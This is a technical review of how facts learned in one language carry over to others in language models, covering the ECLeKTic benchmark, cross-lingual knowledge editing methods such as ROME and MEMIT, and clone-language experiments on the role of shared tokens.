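Experiments with invented facts are usually small and rarely use the strongest available models. ECLeKTic, a benchmark by Goldman and colleagues, can be used to test commercial models without training them. It uses facts that have a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages. One of its facts is that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. Human annotators checked the questions and added missing context so that, for example, a question about a Hebrew television show would make sense in Korean. The final set has 384 questions in all 12 languages.

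Alongside the transfer score, Goldman and colleagues report *overall success*, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly in both languages.

| Model | Scores published | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B | February 2025 | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | February 2025 | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o | February 2025 | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | 41.6% | 65.0% |
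| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025 | 52.6% | 77.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro carried over to other languages roughly three quarters of the facts it could recall in the source language. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models released between 2024 and 2026 on ECLeKTic and two other benchmarks, and concluded in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* that transfer had clearly improved over time.

The remaining failures are mostly failures to recall information from training, rather than to read or write the second language. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly strong hints. Its overall success was about 35% without any hint, and telling it to use its knowledge from other languages hardly changed that. Naming the source language raised the score to 41.4%, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 47.4%. Including the relevant passage in the source language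 raised it to 94.3%, which shows that the model could usually read a passage in one language and answer in another.

However, a higher transfer score doesn't necessarily mean better transfer. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time in every language, then when it is right in German, it will also be right in Korean only 30% of the time. This unreliable recall lowers the transfer score, even though the model recalls the fact equally well in both languages.

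Bajpai and colleagues propose a different measure, the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score. They ask each question ten times in each language and fit a straight line:

t = m × s

Here s is the share of correct answers in the source language, t is the average share in the other languages, and the slope m is the HAT score. A model that does equally well in every language scores 1.

They compared two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The larger model had a higher transfer score, 61% against 53.5%, but both had a HAT score of about 0.82. The larger model recalled more facts, and more reliably, but was no better at transferring them between languages. Goldman and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the Qwen 2.5 models, whose transfer scores rose little beyond 14 billion parameters while their overall success kept improving.

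A HAT score of 0.82 also makes the barrier look much lower than a transfer score of 53.5% does. It means that if a model always answers a question correctly in the source language, it should answer correctly about 82% of the time in other languages. Both measures could still overstate transfer, since a fact missing from the Korean Wikipedia may appear on other Korean websites. Oji and colleagues deleted sentences stating such facts from their Persian training text and found a transfer score of only about 40%, though their model was also much smaller.

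### Overlap, resources and relatedness

Good transfer from English to French could be due to shared tokens, the similarity of two related languages, or the large amount of French text on the web. A few of the results help separate these explanations.

The amount of text in each language can't explain the gap between French and Japanese. Japanese makes up 5.0% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and French 4.4%. Yet Llama 8B recalled three times as many of the Polish people's details in French as in Japanese. Qwen, a Chinese model, also did worse in Chinese than in French or Italian.

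Facts can also transfer between unrelated languages. With Gemini 2.0 Pro, they transferred easily among the seven ECLeKTic languages that use the Latin alphabet, including Indonesian, which is unrelated to the other six. Transfer scores ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian). The 100% score is based on at most 16 German questions, but Goldman and colleagues concluded from the wider pattern that script matters more than language family.

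Zulu seems to contradict this, because it uses the Latin alphabet and GPT-4o-mini still scored only 19%. Names may explain the conflict. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models in 13 languages, using about 800 questions per language, all about which country a city, person, landmark or festival belongs to. The models did about as well in Swahili and Turkish as in languages with far more training text, which Aggarwal and colleagues attribute to the two languages' Latin script. The advantage disappeared when the models had to read who lives where from the prompt, so it probably didn't come from a good command of Swahili or Turkish.

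A Swahili question about Dijon spells the name the same way as the English and French text from which a model learned where the city is. Hindi writes the name in a different script, and when asked in Hindi, Llama-3-70B mistook Dijon for Rio de Janeiro and placed it in Brazil. The Zulu questions about the future contained no names that could link them to the training text in this way. A shared alphabet may therefore help mainly by keeping names the same, which would also fit the difference between CLiKA and the test with Polish names.

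The country questions also show how much the language of the question can matter. Llama-3-70B made errors on 2.4% of them when it answered in the language associated with the country, such as Japanese for Japan, and on 9.9% in other languages. For the smallest Llama model, the figures were 34.7% and 66.0%. Some of this gap may be due to guessing, because a model that defaults to "Japan" when asked a question in Japanese will be right whenever the answer is Japan.

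Shared tokens can't be the only factor, because additional Polish text improved Llama's Polish score on the same questions about the same names. Guo and colleagues also found across five languages that transfer is often uneven between the two directions of a language pair, even though the token overlap is the same both ways. In ECLeKTic, the average transfer score was 78.6% from Hindi to other languages and 59.6% from other languages to Hindi. The two directions use different questions, so some of that difference may come from how easy the facts are. But a model also has to retrieve in Hindi a fact it learned in another language, and how well it does so may depend on how much Hindi text it was trained on.

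## What does editing a fact in one language change in others?

Knowledge editing aims to change one fact in a trained model and leave everything else as it was. The test facts are often deliberately false, so that the model can't have learned them already. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), for example, use the statement that Lyon's twin city is Manila. If someone edits this into a model in English and the model then answers "Manila" when asked in Chinese, the edit has transferred to Chinese. Most edits to a model's weights have failed to transfer between languages. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, take such failures as a sign that models store knowledge in separate places for separate languages.

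### How an edit works

The main editing methods rewrite selected weights by formula, train a second network to do the rewriting, or keep the new fact outside the model and supply it when needed.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) uses a formula. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and in each layer every token has a vector, a long list of numbers that represents it in context. ROME alters one matrix of weights, W, in one layer. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, describe this matrix as a memory. A vector k for the subject is the key, and the product Wk is the value, which influences what the model writes about that subject. The edit about Lyon takes four steps:

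1. Compute the key k₁ at the last token of "Lyon", averaged over several random opening texts.
2. Search for a value v₁ that makes the model continue with "Manila" when it replaces the layer's normal output at that token.
3. Subtract the current value to get the residual r₁ = v₁ − Wk₁, which is the change the edit has to make.
4. Change W so that k₁ now produces v₁, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

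The last step has an exact solution:

ΔW = r₁(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The matrix C records which directions the keys from ordinary text tend to point in. Dividing by C makes the change smaller in directions that many other keys use.

MEMIT extends ROME to edit thousands of facts at once. It spreads the change over several layers. Because so many exact requirements could conflict, it computes the update that best fits the new facts and a sample of old ones overall. AlphaEdit adds a filter that removes the parts of the update most likely to affect existing knowledge.

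MEND trains a second network to edit a model's weights. The network takes the weight change that fine-tuning on a new fact, such as "Lyon's twin city is Manila", would produce and turns it into a more targeted one. It is trained to make the model give the new answer to the edited question without changing its answers to unrelated questions.

External-memory methods do not change the model's weights. SERAC stores edits and uses a classifier to decide whether a question concerns one of them. IKE puts the new fact into the prompt, along with examples of how to use such facts.

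### Four scores in two languages

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) judge edits by four scores in *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. In the examples below, the edit is in English, and the test is in Chinese for every score except reliability.

| Score | What the edited model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Give the new answer to the prompt used for the edit | "The twin city of Lyon is" → Manila |
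| Generality | Give it when the question has other words | Which city is Lyon twinned with? → Manila, in Chinese |
| Locality | Keep its answers to unrelated questions | What is the capital of Peru? → the same answer as before |
| Portability | Draw conclusions from the new fact | In which country is Lyon's twin city? → the Philippines, in Chinese |

Wang and colleagues measure reliability only in the language of the edit, so generality in Chinese is their main measure of transfer. Some later papers also report reliability in Chinese, using a translation of the edit prompt.

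The scoring rule affects the results as much as the question does. Exact match counts only the complete answer as correct, while F1 gives partial credit for shared tokens. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned model scored 22.1 on Chinese generality by F1 but 0.1 by exact match. Almost all of its answers were wrong, but many contained a token or two of the right one.

### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

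Xu, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing*, tested editors on an older kind of multilingual model with facts in 53 languages. They made each edit in English and asked the question in all 53 languages. The expected answer stayed in English, so the model didn't have to translate it.

They trained each editor twice, once on English alone and once across languages. In cross-language training, the editor receives a fact in a randomly chosen language. Training then rewards the new answer to the same question in a second language, and unchanged answers to unrelated questions in a third.

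| Editor | Training languages | New answer given | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | None | 21.9% | 55.7% |
| KnowledgeEditor | English | 37.2% | 50.2% |
| KnowledgeEditor | All | 64.7% | 53.0% |
| Editable Training | English | 51.1% | 17.3% |
| Editable Training | All | 99.8% | 24.5% |
| MEND | English | 24.8% | 61.1% |
| MEND | All | 99.6% | 75.8% |

Plain fine-tuning on the English fact rarely changed the answer in other languages, which Xu and colleagues describe as underfitting. Cross-language training raised MEND's score from 24.8% to 99.6%. Editable Training scored 99.8%, but this is less impressive because the method also changed three quarters of the unrelated answers.

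Wang and colleagues moved to larger models that generate text. They translated ZsRE, an English set of questions and answers, into Chinese and tested seven editing methods in both directions. These are the exact-match generality scores for Baichuan2-7B, the model with the best command of both languages:

| Method | English edit, English question | English edit, Chinese question | Chinese edit, Chinese question | Chinese edit, English question |
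|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.0% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| ROME | 59.9% | 7.5% | 83.7% | 1.1% |
| MEMIT | 73.2% | 11.1% | 88.5% | 1.4% |
| IKE | 70.3% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 69.7% |

ROME and MEMIT worked well in the language of the edit and hardly at all in the other. The language of the edit made almost no difference with IKE, which scored about 70% on English questions and 96% on Chinese ones either way, as one would expect if the model just reads the fact in its prompt. However, IKE had poor locality, since it also changed about half of the answers to unrelated questions.

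But an external memory doesn't guarantee transfer between languages. With another model, Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, SERAC's English edits scored 82.6% on reworded English questions and 2.6% on Chinese ones.

Portability was poor even without a change of language. After MEMIT edited Baichuan2-7B in English, the model answered 1.7% of the English portability questions correctly and 0.6% of the Chinese ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that most methods memorize superficial changes in wording. Because the model also failed in English, the Chinese portability score can't be used to measure a language barrier.

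The same problem affects multi-hop questions, which require chaining several facts, such as what currency is used in Lyon's twin city. Khandelwal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing*, made edits in eight languages, including English, and asked such questions in English. With 100 edits to LLaMA-2, ROME averaged 2.3% and MEMIT 4.2%, while methods that look up edits in an external memory scored 15% to 20%.

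These lookup methods also had a token-overlap problem. For a question about where Bob Dylan was born, one method retrieved the right edit when it was in English, but when the edit was in German, it retrieved a German sentence about the language Dylan speaks. Another method's accuracy was about 20% for edits in Latin-script languages and 11% for the rest, and Swahili edits did better than Chinese, Russian or Hindi ones. This bias toward familiar scripts may come from the retriever, a separate model that searches the memory, so it is not evidence about how the language model stores facts.

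Wu and colleagues tested documents as a more realistic source of new facts. They had ChatGPT write 3,000 English and 1,000 Chinese press releases in the style of *The Guardian* about false facts, such as Lyon's link with Manila. Some methods used the whole document, while others first extracted the fact as a short statement. Documents were harder to edit from than ready-made statements, both within a language and across the two. Even the best method's editing success fell by about 10 points in the main test. English documents tended to give better cross-lingual results than Chinese ones.

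### Reading the edit instead of storing it

The largest improvement since then comes from X-KDE, which Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*. They fine-tune a model on many examples that pair an edit in one language with questions and answers in another. A second round of training discourages answers in the wrong language. The model can then handle new edits without further training, because the system stores them and adds the relevant one to the prompt.

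After English edits to LLaMA2-Chat-7B, X-KDE reached an F1 of 94.8 on the translated Chinese prompts, compared with 67.8 for IKE and 49.9 for ROME. Its score fell to 76.9 without the cross-lingual training examples. It averaged 90.2 across English and 11 other languages.

A score of about 50 on the Chinese prompts is probably close to the floor, because a weak form of fine-tuning scored 51.8 on them despite reaching only 53.5 in English, where ROME reached 96.1. ROME's 49.9 in Chinese therefore doesn't mean that half of its edits transferred.

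X-KDE is useful for keeping a chatbot's answers consistent, but it depends on the model reading the English sentence about Lyon in its prompt when it answers in Chinese. Nothing in the weights connects Lyon with Manila, so the edit has no effect once that sentence is removed.

### Results from 2026

Hu and colleagues argue that translated test sets such as the Chinese ZsRE contain unnatural wording and too few subjects that matter to Chinese speakers. They wrote 1,010 false facts in Chinese, on subjects such as literature and history, then produced English versions. The table shows how well Llama3-8B did after 1,000 edits with MEMIT or with PMET, a related method. Each correct token counts toward the score.

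| Method | Language of the edits | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| MEMIT | English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| PMET | Chinese | 41.8% | 19.5% |
| PMET | English | 43.2% | 19.6% |

MEMIT's edits barely transferred between English and Chinese in either direction, measured against PMET's scores. PMET scored about the same whichever language the edits were in, so it probably changed very little, and its scores give a rough floor. MEMIT's English edits scored 44.4% in Chinese, which looks like fairly good transfer only if that floor is ignored.

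Hu and colleagues also compared the weight changes from the Chinese and English edits. The cosine similarity between them was only 0.03 to 0.04, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When they made the edits in both languages together, the combined weight change was close to the sum of the two separate changes. They interpret this as evidence that knowledge in the two languages occupies separate subspaces.

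Both findings may result more from MEMIT than from the model. For a single fact, MEMIT's weight change is the product of a residual and a term based on the key, so the similarity of two changes is the similarity of their residuals times the similarity of their key terms. If both are 0.2, the weight changes have a similarity of 0.04. MEMIT's formula also adds up the contributions of individual facts before correcting for overlap between them, so one would expect a roughly additive result even if the model stored facts in a shared form.

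Verma and colleagues worked out what an English edit does to a question in another language. The question has its own key, k₂, and multiplying ROME's change by that key gives:

ΔW k₂ = α r₁, with α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The English edit therefore changes the output for the foreign key by its residual r₁ multiplied by α. If the foreign key equals the English key, α is 1 and the full change carries over. In layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, α averaged 0.212 for German, 0.086 for Chinese, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu. At the Hindi average, a Hindi question about Lyon would receive one fortieth of the change that the English question gets.

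Even a full push might go in the wrong direction. A native Hindi edit would produce its own residual, r₂, and most of r₂ is at right angles to r₁, so scaling the English change cannot produce that part. Verma and colleagues consider this mismatch the main obstacle. To check whether layer 20 was a bad choice, they also picked the best of seven layers separately for each of 82 facts, but the mismatch shrank only a little.

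German is a problem for this explanation, because its mismatch (0.91 relative to the length of r₁) was as large as Hindi's (0.90), yet ROME's English edits did much better in German. Many different changes inside a model can produce the same answer, so an English edit doesn't have to match a German one to work in German. Across facts and layers, the total gap between the change needed and the change delivered was only weakly related to the loss in performance (rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.22).

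Verma and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to make its internal vectors for the same subject more alike across languages. The table shows the effect on α and on efficacy, the share of cases in which the edited model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one.

| Language of the question | α before | α after | Efficacy before | Efficacy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.858 | 72.6% | 61.2% |
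| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.579 | 33.6% | 39.5% |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.618 | 49.6% | 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.517 | 46.7% | 59.2% |

A larger α helped in Urdu and Chinese, made no difference in Hindi and coincided with a worse result in German. The extra training also lowered the model's score on a separate test of language understanding by 4 to 8 points, which may have hidden some of the benefit. ROME is also a poor test case, because its efficacy on these facts was only 50.8% in English.

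AlphaEdit's English edits had an efficacy of 97.0% in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. The scores for the three distant languages are hard to interpret. MEMIT, which barely worked even in English here, scored 0.9% in Chinese, so a nearly unchanged model almost always prefers the old answer. AlphaEdit clearly affected the Chinese facts, but the new answer would win about half the time even if the edits had only scrambled them.

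### An edit is not ordinary learning

ROME takes one short statement about Lyon, computes one key from the English name, and changes one matrix. The change it makes is the one that installs the fact while least disturbing everything else. Ordinary training, which has no such restriction, adjusts weights in every layer using many texts that mention Lyon in different contexts and often in several languages. ROME's edit might miss a connection between a model's English and Hindi knowledge of Lyon if that connection runs through other layers or occurs at other words in the sentence.

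Verma and colleagues accept much of this. They note that the layer an editing method changes need not be the layer where the model stores or retrieves the fact, and that their results don't rule out shared representations. The failures of ROME and MEMIT matter in practice, since a correction made in English may leave the error in place for Hindi speakers, but they are weak evidence about how a model stores what it learns from ordinary text. When models were fine-tuned on invented facts, some of those facts carried over to other languages, as in the tests with Polish names.

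The successes of IKE and X-KDE are no better as evidence about how the model stores facts, because both methods put the fact in the prompt. But they make it unlikely that ROME's edits fail because the model understands Chinese poorly.

The remaining cases are successful edits to the weights themselves. AlphaEdit's German result is one, but English and German share an alphabet and many names, so token overlap could account for much of it. When Baichuan2-7B was edited in English and tested in Chinese, MEMIT scored 11.1% and fine-tuning, which had no measurable effect in English, scored 3.5%, but the difference is small.

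The strongest result is still Xu and colleagues' experiment with MEND. The editor received each test fact only in English, about a subject absent from its training, and its change to the weights produced the new answer 99.6% of the time across 53 languages. About three quarters of unrelated answers stayed the same, so the editor was not just forcing the new answer everywhere. Token overlap can't explain a score that high across so many scripts. The model must have processed the same question in different languages similarly enough for one change to affect them all. The English-only version of MEND, working on the same model, almost entirely failed to make such changes. But the editor needed translated examples to learn to make them, and ordinary training on English text might not produce them.

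## Does removing shared tokens by itself stop facts from crossing?

Experiments with clone languages can isolate what the tokens contribute. Clone languages are two copies of one language, usually English, with the same text cut into the same pieces but written with separate sets of tokens. If a model learns a fact in one copy and can't use it in the other, the separate tokens must be the reason. Experiments with English and Chinese don't allow this conclusion, because real languages differ in much more than their tokens.

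### A twin for every token

To clone English, experimenters double the vocabulary and give every token t a twin, t + V, where V is the size of the original vocabulary:

English₁: t₁, t₂, …, tₙ

English₂: t₁ + V, t₂ + V, …, tₙ + V

If V is 65,536 and "celery" is token 12,000 in English₁, it is token 77,536 in English₂. A model can't exploit the constant gap between twins, because it uses each token number only to look up an *embedding*, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. Embeddings normally start out random, so at first the two versions of "celery" are as unrelated as "celery" and "parliament".

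K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, introduced the idea as "Fake-English", which is English text with its character codes shifted. A tokenizer may split this text differently from the original. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) avoids this by adding 2,048 to each token ID instead.

### What is a foreign exposure worth?

Gaber and colleagues used clones to study facts. They generated 2,048 invented facts, such as that Arqous is a spice made from celery stalks, and 200 to 300 short documents about each one in every language, in the style of blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. They mixed these documents into ordinary pretraining text, half of it in each language. Each of the 16 groups of 128 facts had a different combination of exposures in the two languages, with 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in each.

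After training, they asked five multiple-choice questions about each fact in each language. To the accuracy in language A they fitted a straight-line equation:

accuracy in A = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B

N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the model met the fact in languages A and B. β_A is the accuracy gained per exposure in A itself, and β_B is the gain per exposure in B. The cross-lingual equivalence score, CL_eq, compares the two:

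CL_eq (B→A) = 100 × β_B / β_A

A score of 100% means that reading a fact in B helps as much as reading it in A, and 0% means that it doesn't help at all. The published scores are averages of the two directions.

When a 360-million-parameter English–Arabic model was tested on English questions, β_A was 0.000490 and β_B was 0.00000312. A thousand English exposures therefore added 49 percentage points to accuracy, while a thousand Arabic exposures added 0.3 points. The score is 100 × 0.00000312 / 0.000490, or 0.64%. The average score across both directions was 0.9%.

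### Two copies of English

An English–Russian model scored little better, at 1.9%, and an English–Arabic model with 7 billion parameters reached 5.9%. Arabic grammar or poor Arabic text could have lowered the Arabic scores, but not the clone scores for two copies of English, which were −2.6% at the smaller size and −1.5% at the larger. The negative values are noise, since the 95% interval around a single score extends six or seven points in each direction. The facts themselves were easy to learn. In models trained on English alone, accuracy rose from 34% without exposure to 96% after a thousand exposures.

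Gaber and colleagues then gave the small clone model various kinds of help:

| What connects the two copies of English | CL_eq |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.6% |
| The same documents in both copies | −0.1% |
| One fifth of each pair of embeddings tied together | 8.6% |
| Half of each pair tied | 82.7% |
| Nine tenths of each pair tied | 95.8% |
| The 2% most frequent tokens shared outright | 59.9% |
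| Identical starting embeddings, free to change | 78.6% |
| Words from one copy mixed into text in the other | 71.8% |

An embedding in this model is a list of 960 numbers. Tying half of it means that "celery" and its twin always have the same first 480 numbers, while the rest can differ. Transfer rose steeply somewhere between a tied share of one fifth and one half.

Sharing a few common tokens completely worked better than tying all tokens slightly. The most frequent 2% of tokens, about 1,300, make up half of the running text. Frequency mattered more than number. Of two sets that each contained 8% of the vocabulary, the one covering 69% of the text gave 66.9%, and the one covering 47% gave 51.7%. Most tokens in an invented name or an unusual attribute are probably too rare to be in the top 2%. The shared tokens may therefore help more by giving the model reference points for matching other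 tokens to their twins than by expressing the fact themselves.

The last two rows of the table are the most direct test, because in both cases the two copies never shared any tokens. In the word-mixing experiment, the researchers replaced random words with their twins in 60% of the ordinary documents but left the documents about invented facts unchanged. The model therefore saw each fact in unmixed text, and most of the benefit still carried over. Removing shared tokens stops facts from crossing only if the model has no other way to learn which tokens correspond.

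Successful transfer between clones is weaker evidence that the model has learned concepts than it might seem, though. Replacing each word with its twin translates the text perfectly, so the model only has to treat twins alike. If it does, even a crude association between "Arqous" and "celery" will work in both copies.

### Shared tokens without shared meaning

Gaber and colleagues also tried the reverse, giving Arabic the same tokens as English. They replaced each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary of 11 million entries, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. One sentence came out as "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". When two Arabic words had the same translation, the researchers added a number to one of the translations, as in "dog1", to keep the mapping reversible. They used English letters to spell out the few words missing from the dictionary.

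For comparison, they shuffled the dictionary, so that an Arabic word might become an unrelated English one. In another version, they skipped the dictionary and transliterated everything. For the clones, they used one set of tokens for both copies but gave each token a different meaning in each copy.

| Tokens of the second language | Arabic | Russian | Second copy of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate from English | 0.9% | 1.9% | −2.6% |
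| Shared, with the same meanings | 12.6% | 23.3% | 100% |
| Shared, with meanings shuffled | 3.0% | 3.6% | −2.6% |
| Shared through transliteration | −0.3% | not reported | not applicable |

The 100% is true by definition, since two copies with the same tokens and meanings are one language. The other figures show that "token overlap" is too broad an explanation. The faithful and shuffled dictionaries use the same English words, so an unweighted Jaccard index would rate them about equally, yet only the faithful one helped much. Overlap helps when a token means the same thing in both languages, as "Paris" does in English and French. This may be why overlap predicted agreement between languages so well in Qi and colleagues' experiments, which used real languages with many shared names and related words.

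Word associations alone could explain the gain from the faithful dictionary, so the gain isn't evidence that the model learned concepts. Once an Arabic document contains the English tokens for "spice" and "celery", the model can use a word association learned from that document to answer an English question. A model that learned only such associations would improve with the faithful dictionary and fail with the shuffled one, as this model did.

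Merging English and Arabic tokens with the dictionary still left the score more than 87 points short of full equivalence. Gaber and colleagues conclude that linguistic differences may dampen transfer but separate tokens "gate" it, which fits the clones better than it fits Arabic. Some of the Arabic shortfall must come from dictionary errors and differences in grammar, and a model may also learn to recognize which language it is reading and keep each language's facts separate. Mixing words between the languages, which worked well for the clones, raised the English–Arabic score only to 2.2%.

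Even the 12.6% depends on whether one fits a straight line or a curve to the results. Learning slows as exposures accumulate, which a straight line can't represent. The line predicts 49% accuracy for English facts the model never saw, far above the 34% that the English-only models scored on such facts. Gaber and colleagues also fitted a curve that flattens out, which matched the data better and put the score at 0.15% without the dictionary and 0.49% with it. At 0.49%, a thousand exposures in mapped Arabic are worth about five in English. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because the curve's parameters can compensate for one another, which makes its score hard to estimate precisely. Both methods rank the main conditions in mostly the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

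### Why earlier studies found that overlap hardly matters

These results seem to contradict several well-known experiments with BERT, an older type of model that learns by filling in hidden words. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) tested whether a version trained on 104 languages relied on memorized vocabulary. An English-only BERT could find names in foreign text only where the word pieces matched its English training data, and scored near zero in other scripts. The multilingual version depended much less on this overlap, as Philippy, Guo and Haddadan (2023) report in their review, *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer*.

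K and colleagues then removed the overlap altogether. They trained BERT models on two languages, fine-tuned them in English on XNLI and tested them in the other language. The task in XNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores 33%. Replacing English with Fake-English, which shares no tokens with the other language, lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 70.9% in Spanish and from 60.1% to 59.6% in Hindi. Shuffling the words during pretraining lowered accuracy far more, to 43.1% in Hindi.

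Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, found a similarly small loss from removing shared tokens, averaging 1.1 points on XNLI across French, Russian and Chinese. Transfer depended on shared layers. When each language had its own embeddings and its own first six of eight layers, accuracy fell by almost 30 points, to near chance in Russian and Chinese.

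In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) trained a BERT model on English alone, froze everything except the embeddings, and learned new embeddings from text in another language. After fine-tuning in English, this model averaged 67.8% on XNLI across 15 languages, compared with 71.1% for models trained on both languages from the start.

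But a more recent experiment with the same task had a very different result. *False Friends Are Not Foes* describes 24 small models that, like today's chatbots, predict the next token. The researchers trained each model on English and one other language. They ranked the shared tokens by how similar their meanings were in the two languages, then let the languages share all of them, only the more similar half, only the less similar half, or none.

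| XNLI accuracy in | All shared tokens | More similar half | Less similar half | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

Without shared tokens, most scores were close to chance. In Chinese and Arabic, tokens with similar meanings helped much more than the others, even though they were a small part of the text.

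The less similar half may have helped where the shuffled dictionary failed because it kept some real correspondences between the languages, which shuffling destroys. "Less similar" only means the lower half of a ranking, and these tokens made up as much as 80% of the text. They therefore probably included punctuation and other very common tokens that do much the same job in both languages.

Philippy and colleagues suggest that overlap matters most when the languages have different word orders, and that earlier studies missed its importance because they compared languages with similar word orders. This can't explain the Spanish scores, because removing the overlap lowered them by 32 points even though Spanish word order is fairly close to that of English.

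The type of model may matter more. BERT models transferred easily even between clones. After fine-tuning in Fake-English, K and colleagues' model scored 78.0% in Fake-English and 77.5% in ordinary English. But in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) found that next-token models transferred poorly between equally common clones on a similar set of tasks.

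BERT's training also links languages in small ways. The symbol that hides a word is usually the same in every language. Wu and colleagues' training procedure also replaced some words with random ones, sometimes from the other language. When they gave each language its own embeddings and output layer and drew random words from one language only, the average drop on XNLI grew from 1.1 to 4.5 points. This fits the idea that such links help, but none of these experiments compares the two types of model on the same data.

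### How structure can match when facts do not cross

The clone model that scored −2.6% had still learned very similar patterns for its two copies of English. Gaber and colleagues compared the embeddings of twins on a scale where 0 is the similarity of randomly paired tokens and 1 is identity. Twins scored 0.01. They then used 80% of the twins to find a single linear transformation, roughly a rotation and stretching, from one copy to the other. Applying it to the remaining 20% raised their similarity to 0.56.

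The two copies are like accurate maps of the same city printed at different angles. The distances between places agree, but a position on one map is useless on the other until someone works out the rotation. Researchers can find the rotation after training, but the model had not learned it and could predict text well in each copy without it.

The resemblance doesn't require any sharing inside the model either. Gaber and colleagues found that two copies in one model were no more alike than copies in separately trained models. Wu and colleagues had shown that BERT models trained separately on different languages can be aligned fairly well with a linear transformation. The similar structure comes from similar patterns in the languages. This similarity makes transfer possible, but the model still has to connect the two copies.

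A rough connection between languages may be enough for some skills. To recognize a contradiction in Spanish, a model needs to treat Spanish negations somewhat like English ones, and it gets thousands of training examples that involve negation. To answer a Spanish question about Arqous, it has to connect one name to what it learned under another. Getting close to the right name won't help if the neighboring names have different facts attached. This would explain why a skill can cross where a fact does not, although no experiment described here tests both in the same model.

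But even grammar can fail to cross. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* tests this with subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are missing", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. A model trained only on sentences like "The keys are missing" has no evidence of whether the verb should agree with the subject or with the nearest noun.

The researchers trained small models on a first language, with or without sentences that settle the question. They then froze everything except the embeddings and continued training on English text without such sentences. The table shows how much including these sentences in the first language raised accuracy on English agreement, in percentage points.

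| First language | All tokens shared | 1,000 tokens shared | No tokens shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +5.5 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| German | +1.7 | +2.7 | +0.8 |
| Russian | +1.0 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Japanese | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

In the top row, the "second language" is English again, with new token numbers in the right-hand column. The rule is the same, yet almost none of the benefit survived without shared tokens. Sharing a thousand tokens restored it, but only late in training. This again suggests that a model can use a few familiar tokens to work out the rest.

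All of these effects are small. With every token shared, the English-trained model reached only 61.5%, against 50% for guessing, and on a second test with natural sentences, only the English effect was reliable. The experiment resembles Artetxe and colleagues' method, which transferred much more with no ordinary words in common. Their model learned from far more text, so the failure here may partly reflect how little these models had learned.

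### When a model finds the twins by itself

An even split between the two copies may be one of the hardest cases for transfer. Schäfer and colleagues varied the proportions and measured *token efficiency*. This is the amount of text a single-language model would need to predict a language as well as the bilingual model does, divided by the amount of text in that language the bilingual model was trained on. A value above 1 means the other language helped.

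With an even split, efficiency was 0.89 for both copies of English, so the model learned each slightly less well than it would have alone. With a 90/10 split, efficiency for the rarer copy was 2.08, as though the model had read twice as much of it. The average similarity between the embeddings of twin tokens rose from 0.02 to 0.28. Larger models and longer training increased the advantage of an uneven split. Efficiency was also high, at about 1.7, with ten equally common copies.

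A plausible reason is that a model with plenty of text in both copies can learn each separately, whereas a model with little text in one copy, or many copies to learn, gains more by reusing what it has already learned. The pattern was weaker with real languages. When French made up 10% of the training text, it scored 1.05 with separate tokens and 1.27 with shared ones, and the advantage disappeared with longer training. Schäfer and colleagues found no sign that an uneven split brought English and French representations closer together.

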